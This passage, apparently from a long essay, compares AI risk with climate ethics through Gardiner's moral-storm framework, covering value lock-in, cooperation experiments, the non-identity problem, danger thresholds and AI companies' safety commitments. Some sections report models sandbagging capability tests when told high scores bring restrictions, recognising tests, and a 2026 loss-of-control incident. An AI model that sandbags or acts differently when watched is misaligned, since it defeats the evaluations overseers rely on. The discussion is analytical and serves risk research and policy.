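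Gardiner objects that all buck-passing subjects later people to the "arbitrary and apparently unaccountable power" of earlier ones. Later generations under a permanent regime would be subject to an extreme form of this power, held by the regime's founders. Fear for themselves would not deter the founders, because they would expect to benefit from the regime. A leader might work hard to prevent an AI takeover and still want to rule permanently himself.

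Lock-in differs from climate change in that only one generation has to act badly. Suppose, as in the example of four generations, that G1 gains 1 by creating the regime and each later generation loses 3. G2 and G3 have no choice to make, so the harm does not build up as it does with carbon. Prevention is therefore more urgent than with emissions, where a better generation could at least stop adding to the problem. Radical life extension could make matters worse. If people lived for 1,400 years, the founders might still be in charge long after they would otherwise have died and given reformers a chance.

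Accumulative AI risk lies between extinction and lock-in, because it could harm the people who cause it and also leave their children with weakened institutions.

### Two experiments on sacrificing for later people

The theory predicts that people will sacrifice less when someone else gets the benefit. Jacquet and colleagues tested this in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013). They gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. If a group paid in at least €120, every player secured another €45. If it fell short, there was a 90 per cent chance that they would all lose the €45.

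A player who paid €2 every round in a successful group would finish with €65, the €20 she had kept plus the €45. If she paid nothing and the group failed, she could expect €44.50 on average. Players who trusted one another therefore had a selfish reason to pay, as in a stag hunt.

The researchers varied when the €45 would arrive and who would benefit. Seven of 10 groups reached the target when players would receive the money the next day, and 4 of 11 did when they had to wait seven weeks. In the last version, the money would pay for planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit people decades later, and none of the 11 groups succeeded. With so few groups, chance could explain the difference between the first two results, but it probably doesn't explain why every group failed in the last version. That version both delayed the benefit much longer and gave it to people other than the players.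 The results therefore suggest that losing a personal reward matters a great deal, but they cannot show how much of the effect came from delay alone.

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser and colleagues (2014) studied a resource that passes from one group to another. Each "generation" was five people, recruited online, who shared a pool of 100 units and could each take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if they took no more than 50 altogether; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Even if four people took only 10 each, a fifth who took 20 would bring the total to 60 and leave nothing for later groups.

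When people decided separately, groups almost always destroyed the resource, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. In another version, all five people voted and each received the median of the five votes. Groups then consistently preserved the resource, but voting worked only when the result bound everyone. It worked because a majority could restrain the greedy, and people willing to cooperate knew that their restraint would not be wasted.

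Hauser's later review, *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a further experiment in which generations overlapped. Overlap helped people cooperate, through a mixture of altruism and some expectation of a return, but the researchers found only limited evidence that self-interest alone could sustain cooperation. This gives some support to Gardiner's doubts about Gauthier's chain of cooperation.

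Experiments with students and online volunteers playing for small sums can show whether changing a rule changes behaviour, but they are weak evidence of how a chief executive would act with billions of dollars and perhaps her own life at stake. The "future generations" in Hauser and colleagues' game were also strangers who would play soon afterwards, not people born centuries later. Still, most groups failed even when many of their members were willing to sacrifice something. The problem was the lack of a binding rule, which fits Gardiner's view that obliviousness in institutions matters more than ruthlessness in people.

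AI is unusual because the people deciding may suffer the disaster but may also win an enormous prize, and neither game included this combination. Researchers could add it by giving any group that took too much a bonus along with a chance of losing all its earnings. They could then vary when the loss came and whether it fell on that group or the next. If players became careful when the loss was their own and stayed careful as the bonus grew, near harm would be a real safeguard. If they gambled anyway, Bostrom's surgery analogy would be a better guide to their behaviour than Gardiner's account of buck-passing.

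### Evidence that would settle the matter

For AI, the most useful evidence would show how long a dangerous system can operate before the damage appears. If systems that escape control cause obvious harm within months, the people responsible will suffer from it, and little of Gardiner's intergenerational storm will apply to AI. But if a system can appear safe for thirty years while people come to depend on it, the people who installed it may escape the consequences.

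It would also help to know which protections people are willing to pay for. Measures against a takeover in the next few years protect the people who fund them. Limits on how far a government may use AI to entrench itself, and research on keeping control of systems that do not exist yet, mainly protect people born later. If companies and governments spent heavily on the first kind of protection and almost nothing on the second, they would be behaving as Gardiner predicts. If they neglected both, the cause would more likely be the race between them, or a belief that the gamble is worth taking.

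## Whether ethical theory and science are equal to AI risk

People who want to protect later generations still need to know how much they should give up for them and how likely the danger is. Gardiner's theoretical storm is the lack of good answers to questions about scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations, people whose existence depends on present choices, and animals and nature. But a gap in theory hinders action only where rival theories recommend different things. Nobody needs a complete ethical theory to see that it is wrong to take a one in ten risk of killing everyone for a small profit. AI makes the questions about fairness between generations easier in some cases, and his other questions harder.

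### Fairness between generations

Economists compare costs at different times by discounting, which reduces a future amount by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. $1 million of harm in 200 years counts as about $137,000 today at 1 per cent a year, but only $58 at 5 per cent. The same climate policy can therefore look worthwhile at one rate and wasteful at another, and economists and philosophers have argued for decades about which rate is right. If the harm comes in five years, the two rates give $951,000 and $784,000, a difference that would change few decisions.

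This problem is therefore much smaller for a near-term AI disaster than for value lock-in. Most people who suffered under an entrenched regime would be born long after its founders took power, and a high discount rate would give their losses almost no weight.

### The non-identity problem

Present choices affect which people will exist and how well they will live. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored the resulting puzzle, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

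Suppose a government rushes AI into its courts, police and civil service, which changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Mia is born in 2090, in a country whose citizens can no longer remove their rulers. Her life is worth living, but it is much worse than the lives people would have had under a more cautious policy. Under that policy, however, her parents would never have met and she would never have existed, so the rushed policy did not make her worse off. If an act is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, the government seems to have done Mia no wrong.

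Many philosophers find that conclusion unacceptable but disagree about how to avoid it. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This explains Mia's case but does not cover choices that change the size of the population. Others argue that Mia has a right to a say in how she is governed, and that the policy led to the violation of that right even though she would not exist without the policy. Gardiner's idea of a squandering generation suggests another answer, that a generation can fail as a trustee regardless of who its successors are.

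The non-identity problem hardly applies to an AI catastrophe in the next few years, because nearly all the victims are already alive. It is as difficult for slow damage to institutions as it is for climate change.

### Whether it matters that future people never exist

Extinction raises a further question, because there would then be no Mia to compare with anyone. Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. With a population of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Someone who counts only harm to people who exist will think the difference between peace and the first war is much greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second ends human history. If humanity would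 otherwise have lasted another thousand generations of 8 billion people each, the second war also prevents 8 trillion lives.

The simplest theory that counts those lives adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. Ten billion excellent lives, with a well-being of 100 each, total 1,000 billion. Two trillion lives barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, total 2,000 billion, so the theory ranks them higher. Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion.

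The opposing view is that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself. The philosopher John Broome objects to this view. Suppose a couple could have a child with an untreated illness, whose life would be worth 50, or the same child with treatment, whose life would be worth 80. If each outcome is exactly as good as having no child, they must be equally good, but treatment is plainly better. Defenders can reply that having a child and having none are impossible to rank, rather than exactly equal in value.

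The dispute matters less for safety spending than for decisions about delay. A programme that removed a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction would save 80,000 living people on average. Even at $1 million a life, a tenth of the figure American agencies use, it would be worth $80 billion. Counting the 8 trillion later lives would make it worth far more, but the theories agree that it is worth funding if it costs less than $80 billion. They disagree more sharply when safety requires delay, because some people alive today would die waiting for the medicine that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will bring, whereas later generations would get the medicine anyway and would mainly want humanity to survive.

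### The moral status of AI systems

Gardiner describes a tyranny of humanity over the nonhuman, which could extend to AI systems. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, and many philosophers think this requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues listed indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

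Evidence about whether animals have feelings comes from their behaviour, their nervous systems and their shared ancestry with humans. An AI system shares no ancestry with us, and its behaviour is a poor guide because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing and its developer can train it to claim or deny them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define the capabilities relevant to loss of control by what a system observably does, and make no assumption about whether any system is conscious. This is sensible for safety work, because an unconscious system could still be dangerous, but it leaves open what people might owe to the system.

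AI also makes the other theoretical gaps harder to address. A developer can quickly make a million copies of a system, and if the copies have moral status, the company's engineers face questions of population ethics. The non-identity problem also arises if a company trains a system to want only to serve. The company could argue that this didn't make the system worse off, because one with other wants would have been a different system.

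Duties to AI systems could conflict with safety. Researchers deceive models in tests, confine them and shut them down, all of which might wrong the models if they have interests of their own. Bengio and colleagues observe that some people who become attached to AI systems may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. If that weakened human control, machines could gain power over people and animals. Climate ethics offers little help with this conflict because power stations have no interests.

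### What climate scientists can measure

Scientists measure carbon dioxide in parts per million and temperature in degrees. They can also run a climate model from a past date and compare its results with what happened next. Important uncertainties remain. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) cites an estimate that the threshold for the large polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million, which is a wide range but on a scale that everyone accepts.

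Chatonsky contrasts this with AI, for which nobody has a reliable scientific method of verifying that a highly capable system is aligned. Capability evaluations test whether a system can do something, such as break into a network, while alignment concerns what it will do when it has the chance, including in situations no tester thought of. For example, tests that always included monsters would not have revealed that the system would keep collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

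More capable systems are also harder to test, because they can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Suppose that one in ten systems is misaligned, and that a test catches 90 per cent of those and passes every aligned one. A system that passes has a 1.1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If misaligned systems usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20 per cent of them, that chance rises to 8.2 per cent, which is only slightly lower than the 10 per cent chance before the test.

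Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open scientific problem. They also find it hard to say how dangerous a model's capabilities must be before governments should require safeguards. Even if governments agreed on a threshold, researchers might not know when a model had crossed it, because capabilities can combine in ways that nobody yet understands.

### What scientific panels can do

The *International AI Safety Report* is the work of over 100 experts, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The report brings together evidence on the risks of the most advanced AI and makes no specific policy recommendations. The February 2026 edition concluded that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to escape human control, and that current systems posed no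 immediate risk of doing so.

That conclusion was soon out of date. The UN General Assembly had created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and in September 2026 the panel published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed this had now come together in a real system. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

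The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who serve in a personal capacity and include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. According to the panel (2026), most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so a shared assessment is especially useful to them. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may arrive too late for governments to act on it. Its next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and so leaves out one of the strongest motives for a race between states.

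In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the definition of AI in the panel's report omits the people who develop and train it. He points out that the same report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. A definition will not change the evidence about what AI systems do, but it could affect whom governments hold responsible.

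Chatonsky proposes a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that would publish new assessments perhaps every six months. The UN panel already does part of this job, and its faster process suits AI better than the IPCC's would. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown but takes time. The UN panel does not need this approval, and it published its brief about two months after the Hugging Face incident.

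The most useful parts of Chatonsky's proposal go beyond reviewing research. He wants shared facilities for testing models, common definitions of dangerous capabilities, and protection for researchers who see misalignment first. A panel of reviewers can report how much scientists disagree about where the danger begins, but narrowing that disagreement requires experiments.

### Experiments with a danger line

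How much that matters depends on whether people cooperate better when they know where the danger lies. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) introduced the game that Jacquet and colleagues later adapted. In both versions, each student in a group of six received €40, and the group had ten rounds to contribute a total of €120. The original had 30 groups and no later bonus. Players kept whatever money they had left if their group reached the target, but risked losing all of it if the group fell short.

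The researchers set that risk at 90, 50 or 10 per cent. A player who paid €2 every round in a successful group kept €20, while a player who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one in ten did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. Every group knew exactly how much it needed, so knowing where the danger begins does not guarantee that a group will avoid it.

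Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment tested what happens when the threshold is uncertain, using 40 groups of ten students. Each player had €11 for buying chips to contribute, up to 10 at €0.10 each and another 10 at €1 each, plus €20 that could not be spent on chips. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05. If a group contributed too few chips, each player lost a further sum, usually €15. Players first proposed a group target and announced non-binding pledges, then made a single contribution.

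Groups needed to contribute 150 chips when the threshold was known. When it was uncertain, a spinning wheel set it between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the size of the loss. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added narrower ranges for the threshold, with ten groups of ten players for each range.

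| Experiment | Danger line | Loss if the group falls short | Groups sure of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Milinski and colleagues** | €120 | 90% chance of losing savings | 5 of 10 |
| **Milinski and colleagues** | €120 | 50% chance | 1 of 10 |
| **Milinski and colleagues** | €120 | 10% chance | 0 of 10 |
| **Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012** | 150 chips | €15 | 8 of 10 |
| **Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012** | 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 |
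| **Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012** | 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| **Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012** | 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 |
| **Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014** | 145 to 155 chips | €15 | 4 of 10 |
| **Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014** | 140 to 160 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 |
| **Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014** | 135 to 165 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 |

The 2014 paper also gives results for 150 chips and for 100 to 200 chips. They match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same groups, so they are not an independent replication.

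Uncertainty about the line also changed how players used their pledges. When the line was known and the loss was €15, players pledged about 15 chips each and contributed about the same. When the line was uncertain, they pledged nearly 16 but contributed fewer than 8. Many had used their pledges to encourage the others. The two groups that failed with a known line did so because one player in each gave far less than pledged.

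### Why the position of the line matters more than the damage

A known line makes each player's contribution decisive. Suppose the line is at 150 chips and nine players contribute 15 each. The tenth can reach it by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones for €6. She gets €0.75 back from these chips, so contributing nothing would save her at most €5.25 and cost her €15. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, she would still lose at least €10 to save €5.25. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in this situation "nature herself enforces an agreement".

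When the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a group needs 200 chips to be sure of safety, or 20 from each player. But the last chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. It is worth €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 that the chip returns) and €2 to all ten players together. Uncertainty about the line therefore turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the players would like everyone to buy but each does better to hold back.

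The same arithmetic shows how much uncertainty is compatible with cooperation. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the possible positions of the line cover a range of R chips, one chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by €15/R, so buying it is worthwhile only if R is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg's results changed near that value. With a range of 10 chips, four groups bought enough to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of it. With a range of 20, every group failed.

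Repeated play makes uncertainty less destructive. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a version of Milinski's game played by 240 people in Australia, in groups of six. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 per cent when the threshold was $120, and 42 per cent when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Other groups began with the wide range and received a warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing the range to $84 to $156 did not help. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the chance to 61 per cent, though with only ten groups in each version this could be luck. Only two of those ten groups paid the full $132 that would have made them safe, which required just $22 from each player.

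### An AI point of no return

No researcher has run such an experiment about AI, but the same reasoning applies to a point beyond which people could not regain control. Suppose that a developer improves its systems in equal steps, gains 1 from each, and will reach a point of no return somewhere in the next 100 steps. If the developer crosses that point, it loses 50 and the rest of the world loses 5,000.

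If everyone knew that the point was at step 40, the developer would protect everyone else by acting in its own interest. It would stop at step 39, since it would lose 50 and gain only 1 by taking another step. If the point is equally likely to be at any of the 100 steps, the first step carries a 1 per cent risk. The developer's expected loss is only 0.5, so it goes ahead. The risk rises with each safe step and reaches 2 per cent after 50 steps, when the expected loss equals the gain. A developer that stops there has already run an even chance of disaster. For the world as a whole, even the first step was not worth taking, because its expected loss was about 50. A rival would make it harder for the developer to stop, as in the game between two developers.

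There is reason to expect AI developers to cooperate better than the students did, because the more people stand to lose, the more uncertainty about the line cooperation can survive. With a loss of €95, Barrett and Dannenberg's players would have had reason to cooperate even when the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. A developer who expected to die in an AI catastrophe would lose far more than that. But every player in the experiment knew that the loss was real, while some of the people who would have to agree on AI think the danger doesn't exist.

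Having fewer decision-makers also helps. If the ten players had formed two blocs of five, each bloc would have gained €0.75 from the lower risk and €0.25 in returns for every €1 chip, breaking even. Any larger loss would have made full cooperation worthwhile. This is encouraging for an agreement between two governments, but the two blocs would have represented everyone in the game, while the American and Chinese governments represent less than a quarter of the world's people and may ignore the losses of the rest.

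The position of an AI danger line may also depend on what people do. Bengio and colleagues note that the risk varies with a system's permissions, its access to resources and the importance of what it controls. A model that is safe in a sealed test might be dangerous with access to a power grid. Better safeguards could move the line further away, an option that Barrett and Dannenberg's players did not have. But a movable line is also harder to express as a single number in a treaty.

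### What would make a danger line credible

Researchers would first need a measurement that predicts how AI systems behave outside tests. They could score models before release, use the scores to predict which models would break their instructions in use, and compare the predictions with reports of real incidents. If the predictions were repeatedly correct, including for models that could recognise a test, governments would have a scale comparable to parts per million of carbon dioxide.

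Rival governments would also have to trust the evidence for a danger line. If a leading company announced one, it might look like an attempt to stop others from catching up. The evidence would be stronger if American and Chinese laboratories tested the same models separately and found that control began to fail at about the same point. Their estimates would have to agree closely enough for each government to see that its own next step was likely to matter. Both governments would also need the estimates while they could still stop, since Hurlstone and colleagues warn that the surest way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it.

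Governments could instead choose a line well short of the suspected danger. For example, they could forbid any system that can copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. Testers can check parts of that ability directly, such as whether a system can pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Climate negotiators similarly adopted a limit of 2°C, though Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists had not identified that temperature as the threshold for danger. But fear of crossing a chosen line is unlikely to deter a government that believes the real danger is further away. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which can work whether or not a country fears the damage.

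## Whether the AI debate shows moral corruption

Even if researchers found a credible danger line for AI, people who would lose by stopping could find reasons to dispute it. Gardiner thinks a perfect moral storm leaves people "extremely vulnerable to moral corruption", his term for distorted thinking that is convenient for those who would have to act. People on several sides of the AI debate accuse one another of something similar. Critics say AI companies talk about safety to win trust, and others say warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing.

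### Eight ways to distort a debate

Gardiner lists eight strategies of moral corruption but explains only some of them. The table uses the ordinary meanings of the others, and its AI examples are invented.

| Strategy | What people do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| **Distraction** | Turn attention to something less important | A minister answers a question about loss of control by announcing coding lessons for schools. |
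| **Complacency** | Treat the problem as if it were in hand | A regulator stops asking questions once a model has passed one test. |
| **Unreasonable doubt** | Demand proof that no evidence could supply | A senator wants certainty that a disaster will happen before voting for any precaution. |
| **Selective attention** | Mention only the considerations that favour one side | A lobbyist discusses the cost of a rule but never the harm it would prevent. |
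| **Delusion** | Believe something false because it is comforting | Engineers convince themselves that a system would never deceive them. |
| **Pandering** | Offer what suits powerful people instead of what the problem requires | Governments announce a safety treaty that changes nobody's plans. |
| **False witness** | Misreport what they have done | A company calls a test independent when its own staff ran it. |
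| **Hypocrisy** | Profess a principle and act against it | An executive calls for regulation and pays lobbyists to defeat it. |

Selective attention is especially hard to expose because it requires no false statements. In 2006 Gardiner observed that politicians dwell on whatever seems to excuse inaction on climate, such as scientific uncertainty or a calculation with a high discount rate, and say less about the scientific consensus or the burden on later generations. The AI debate has just as many real difficulties to dwell on. Experts disagree about the danger, foreign rivals exist, and delay could postpone useful medicines.

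Someone who applies an uneven standard of proof may be choosing among these difficulties for convenience. Suppose a company tells investors that its systems will do most office work within five years, but tells legislators that such systems are too speculative to regulate. It could defend either statement on its own, but it is treating the same forecast as reliable when it attracts money and doubtful when it might bring restrictions.

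Gardiner illustrates moral corruption with Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood promises his dying father that he will help his stepmother and half-sisters, and decides to give the sisters £3,000. His wife, Fanny, argues that half-sisters are barely relations and that the money would be a loss to their own son. John halves the gift, then considers a yearly allowance, then an occasional £50, and finally settles on helping the women move house and sending them fish and game. At each step he accepts a convenient interpretation of his promise without openly rejecting it.

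Gardiner is more concerned with John than with Fanny, because John has to decide. For the same reason, he worries less about the people who offer a distorting argument than about the governments and publics who might accept it. His concern is public discourse, so he asks how to fight corruption, "not who to blame for it". An AI executive could therefore sincerely make an argument that a government would be corrupt to accept.

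### The Paris Agreement as a shadow solution

Gardiner's main recent example is the Paris Agreement, which he considers a shadow solution and a case of pandering. He distinguishes three problems that governments might be trying to solve with a climate agreement: how to protect their citizens indefinitely, how to protect only the people now alive, and how to protect political and economic leaders over the next few elections or business cycles. An agreement could solve the second or third problem and fail badly at the first, while its makers told the public that they had protected future generations.

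He finds several signs of this in the agreement. Each country writes its own plan, chooses its own baseline and faces no penalty for missing its target. The text originally said that developed countries "shall" make certain efforts, but this was changed to "should" at the last moment, which the French hosts described as correcting a typographical error. A global stocktake every five years reviews only collective progress, so it does not single out a country that has fallen behind. A separate compliance committee has to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

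The usual forecasts also hide part of the danger. In 2024 the research group Climate Action Tracker's middle estimate was that the world was on course for 2.7°C of warming by 2100, but the group also gave a 10 per cent chance of 3.6°C or more. Gardiner thinks that judging policy by a 50 per cent chance of success is "shamefully irresponsible" when young people and those not yet born would suffer if it failed.

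In 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme conceded that climate action was inadequate but said it would be wrong to call this a failure of the Paris Agreement. It pointed to falling emissions projections, net-zero pledges, better governance and the rapid spread of renewable energy. According to the UN's own stocktake, projected warming for 2100 fell from 3.0 to 3.2°C at the time of the Paris conference to 2.4 to 2.6°C in 2022.

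Gardiner replies that the Paris Agreement may not have caused the improvement, since countries often pledge what they already intended to do. He compares the agreement's defenders to a coach who promised a championship but has no chance of reaching the playoffs, and who claims credit for beating a couple of weak teams. He also says his theory predicts some progress, because people protecting themselves will do more as the danger gets closer.

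That last reply makes his theory hard to refute, since both inaction and modest action would support it. But the theory does predict that a generation mainly protecting itself would favour sea defences, military spending and quick technological fixes over deep cuts in emissions. If governments made steep cuts that required real sacrifices from living people, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The Paris Agreement has not produced such cuts, although its defenders can reasonably say that emissions might have been higher without it.

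### Arming the future, and creative myopia

One quick fix is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. A popular case for researching it, which Gardiner calls the "Arm the Future" argument, goes roughly like this:

1. Cutting emissions would be the best response to climate change.
2. Governments have done too little and will probably continue to do too little.
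3. People may therefore face a choice between climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
4. Geoengineering would be the lesser evil.
5. They will be able to choose it only if research begins now.

Gardiner accepts that geoengineering could be justified in some circumstances. He objects that the argument includes political inertia in its second step but leaves it out afterward. Responsible geoengineering would need a legitimate authority to control it and compensation for countries whose rainfall it disrupted. Governments that refuse to pay for emissions cuts would probably refuse to pay for these too, and might choose a cheap form of geoengineering that protected only themselves. He calls this the paradox of political inertia.

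He also describes a pattern of reasoning called *creative myopia*. A person gives strong moral reasons for an act, but those reasons support it only because the person has ruled out better options. The same reasons would support the better options more strongly, and they are also reasons to condemn the person's motives for ruling them out.

For example, a landlord buys blankets for his tenants because they will otherwise be cold. Concern for the tenants is a reason to buy blankets rather than do nothing, but it is a stronger reason to mend the boiler, which he has ruled out to save money. If the boiler were beyond repair, buying blankets would be decent. The charge of creative myopia therefore depends on who ruled out the better option and why.

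### The argument for staying at the frontier

Gardiner's idea of moral corruption is a good test of the argument that careful AI developers give for building systems they consider dangerous, though he does not discuss that argument. OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic describes its position as a calculated bet. It reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others.

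The strongest version of the argument claims both that someone else would do the same harm and that a careful company can do good by staying in the lead. A leading developer can study dangerous behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. It can also set an example for its rivals, as Amodei hopes Anthropic will, and governments listen to companies that know the technology at first hand. If a careful company left, it would lose these advantages, and its customers and many of its staff might go to a less careful rival.

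Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careful company leaves the frontier and 16 per cent if it stays. Suppose also that a binding limit on all developers would cut the risk to 8 per cent, and that the limit would have a 30 per cent chance of passing with the company's full support and no chance without it.

| The company's choice | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| **Leave the frontier** | 20% |
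| **Stay, without supporting a limit** | 16% |
| **Stay and support a limit** | 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 16% = 13.6% |

The company says it stays to reduce the risk, but that is an even better reason to stay and support the limit. If it opposes the limit to protect its revenue, its argument is a case of creative myopia. If the limit would fail whatever the company does, the better option is unavailable and the argument for staying holds. This assumes that the company's presence lowers the risk. If its presence makes rivals hurry enough to push the risk above 20 per cent, the company should leave.

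Real companies differ on this test. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's stronger safety bill. Anthropic supported the milder SB 53, and its chief executive wants the US government to have the power to block dangerous models. Both of Anthropic's positions are attempts to make the better option available, so its argument is not a clear case of creative myopia. But the company also earns a great deal by staying, so outsiders have good reason to check its estimate of how much its presence helps.

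The paradox of political inertia applies more directly. The argument rests on the premise that competition prevents developers from holding back, but it also relies on one developer to remain more careful than its rivals while competing with them for customers, staff and investment. The companies' record on their own promises is the best available evidence on whether a developer can do this.

### Whether companies kept their promises

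In 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine others joined later. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect the weights from theft and report what the models could and could not do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some may have had good security they chose not to describe, but outsiders could not tell.

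At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would define the level at which risks became intolerable and explain what it would do if it could not keep a model below that level. Four more companies joined later. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published policies by March 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had issued only a draft by then and later missed its own deadline for a final version.

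The disputes continued after companies published frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google, which had labelled the first release experimental, said it was honouring the commitments.

Companies have also revised their frameworks, sometimes loosening them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead.

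Some revisions added protections. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind began to track the risk of harmful manipulation. A company should also be free to correct a rule that proves badly designed. Anthropic delayed a model later in 2026 even though it no longer had a rule requiring it to. But a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. If a company may withdraw its promise because rivals are moving fast, the promise doesn't give those rivals the assurance that players in a stag hunt need.

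The voluntary system is designed much like the Paris Agreement. Each company writes its own plan, sets its own threshold for danger, judges its own compliance and faces no penalty for changing the plan. A government that treats such a system as sufficient is accepting a shadow solution, even if everyone who wrote the plans was sincere.

Critics call it "safetywashing" when a company presents ordinary work as a contribution to safety. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which Gardiner accuses the Paris Agreement of. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities. On many of the tests, more capable models scored higher simply because they were more capable. For example, a model that knows more facts will usually do better on a test of truthful answers, but the score may be poor evidence of whether it would deceive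 someone to achieve a goal. A developer that had done no safety work could still advertise the higher score as progress on safety. The more accurate answers would be a real benefit, but that label would be misleading.

### The charge that extinction is the distraction

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that people who warn about existential risk make dramatic predictions that distract from harms AI is doing now, such as biased decisions, invented information and lost privacy. In one study they cite, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They also point to a conflict of interest, because many leaders of the public discussion of AI ethics profit from AI.

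Jecker and colleagues also think nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections are at least as likely as AI to become existential threats. If so, they argue, it would be odd to halt AI for fear of extinction while doing little about the others. This is a fair test for selective attention, though a person could pass it by taking all four threats more seriously. They do not dismiss existential risk, but want people to consider it alongside other ethical concerns.

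Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar complaint about the research. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered the power of large technology companies or the infrastructure on which AI depends. They want regulators to attend to how societies are using AI now. But they collected the papers in September 2024, so the review leaves out newer evidence such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

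The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation as a rough guide, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even at that probability, a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would mean 800 deaths on average. Anyone who wants to ignore the risk therefore has to be extremely confident that it is tiny.

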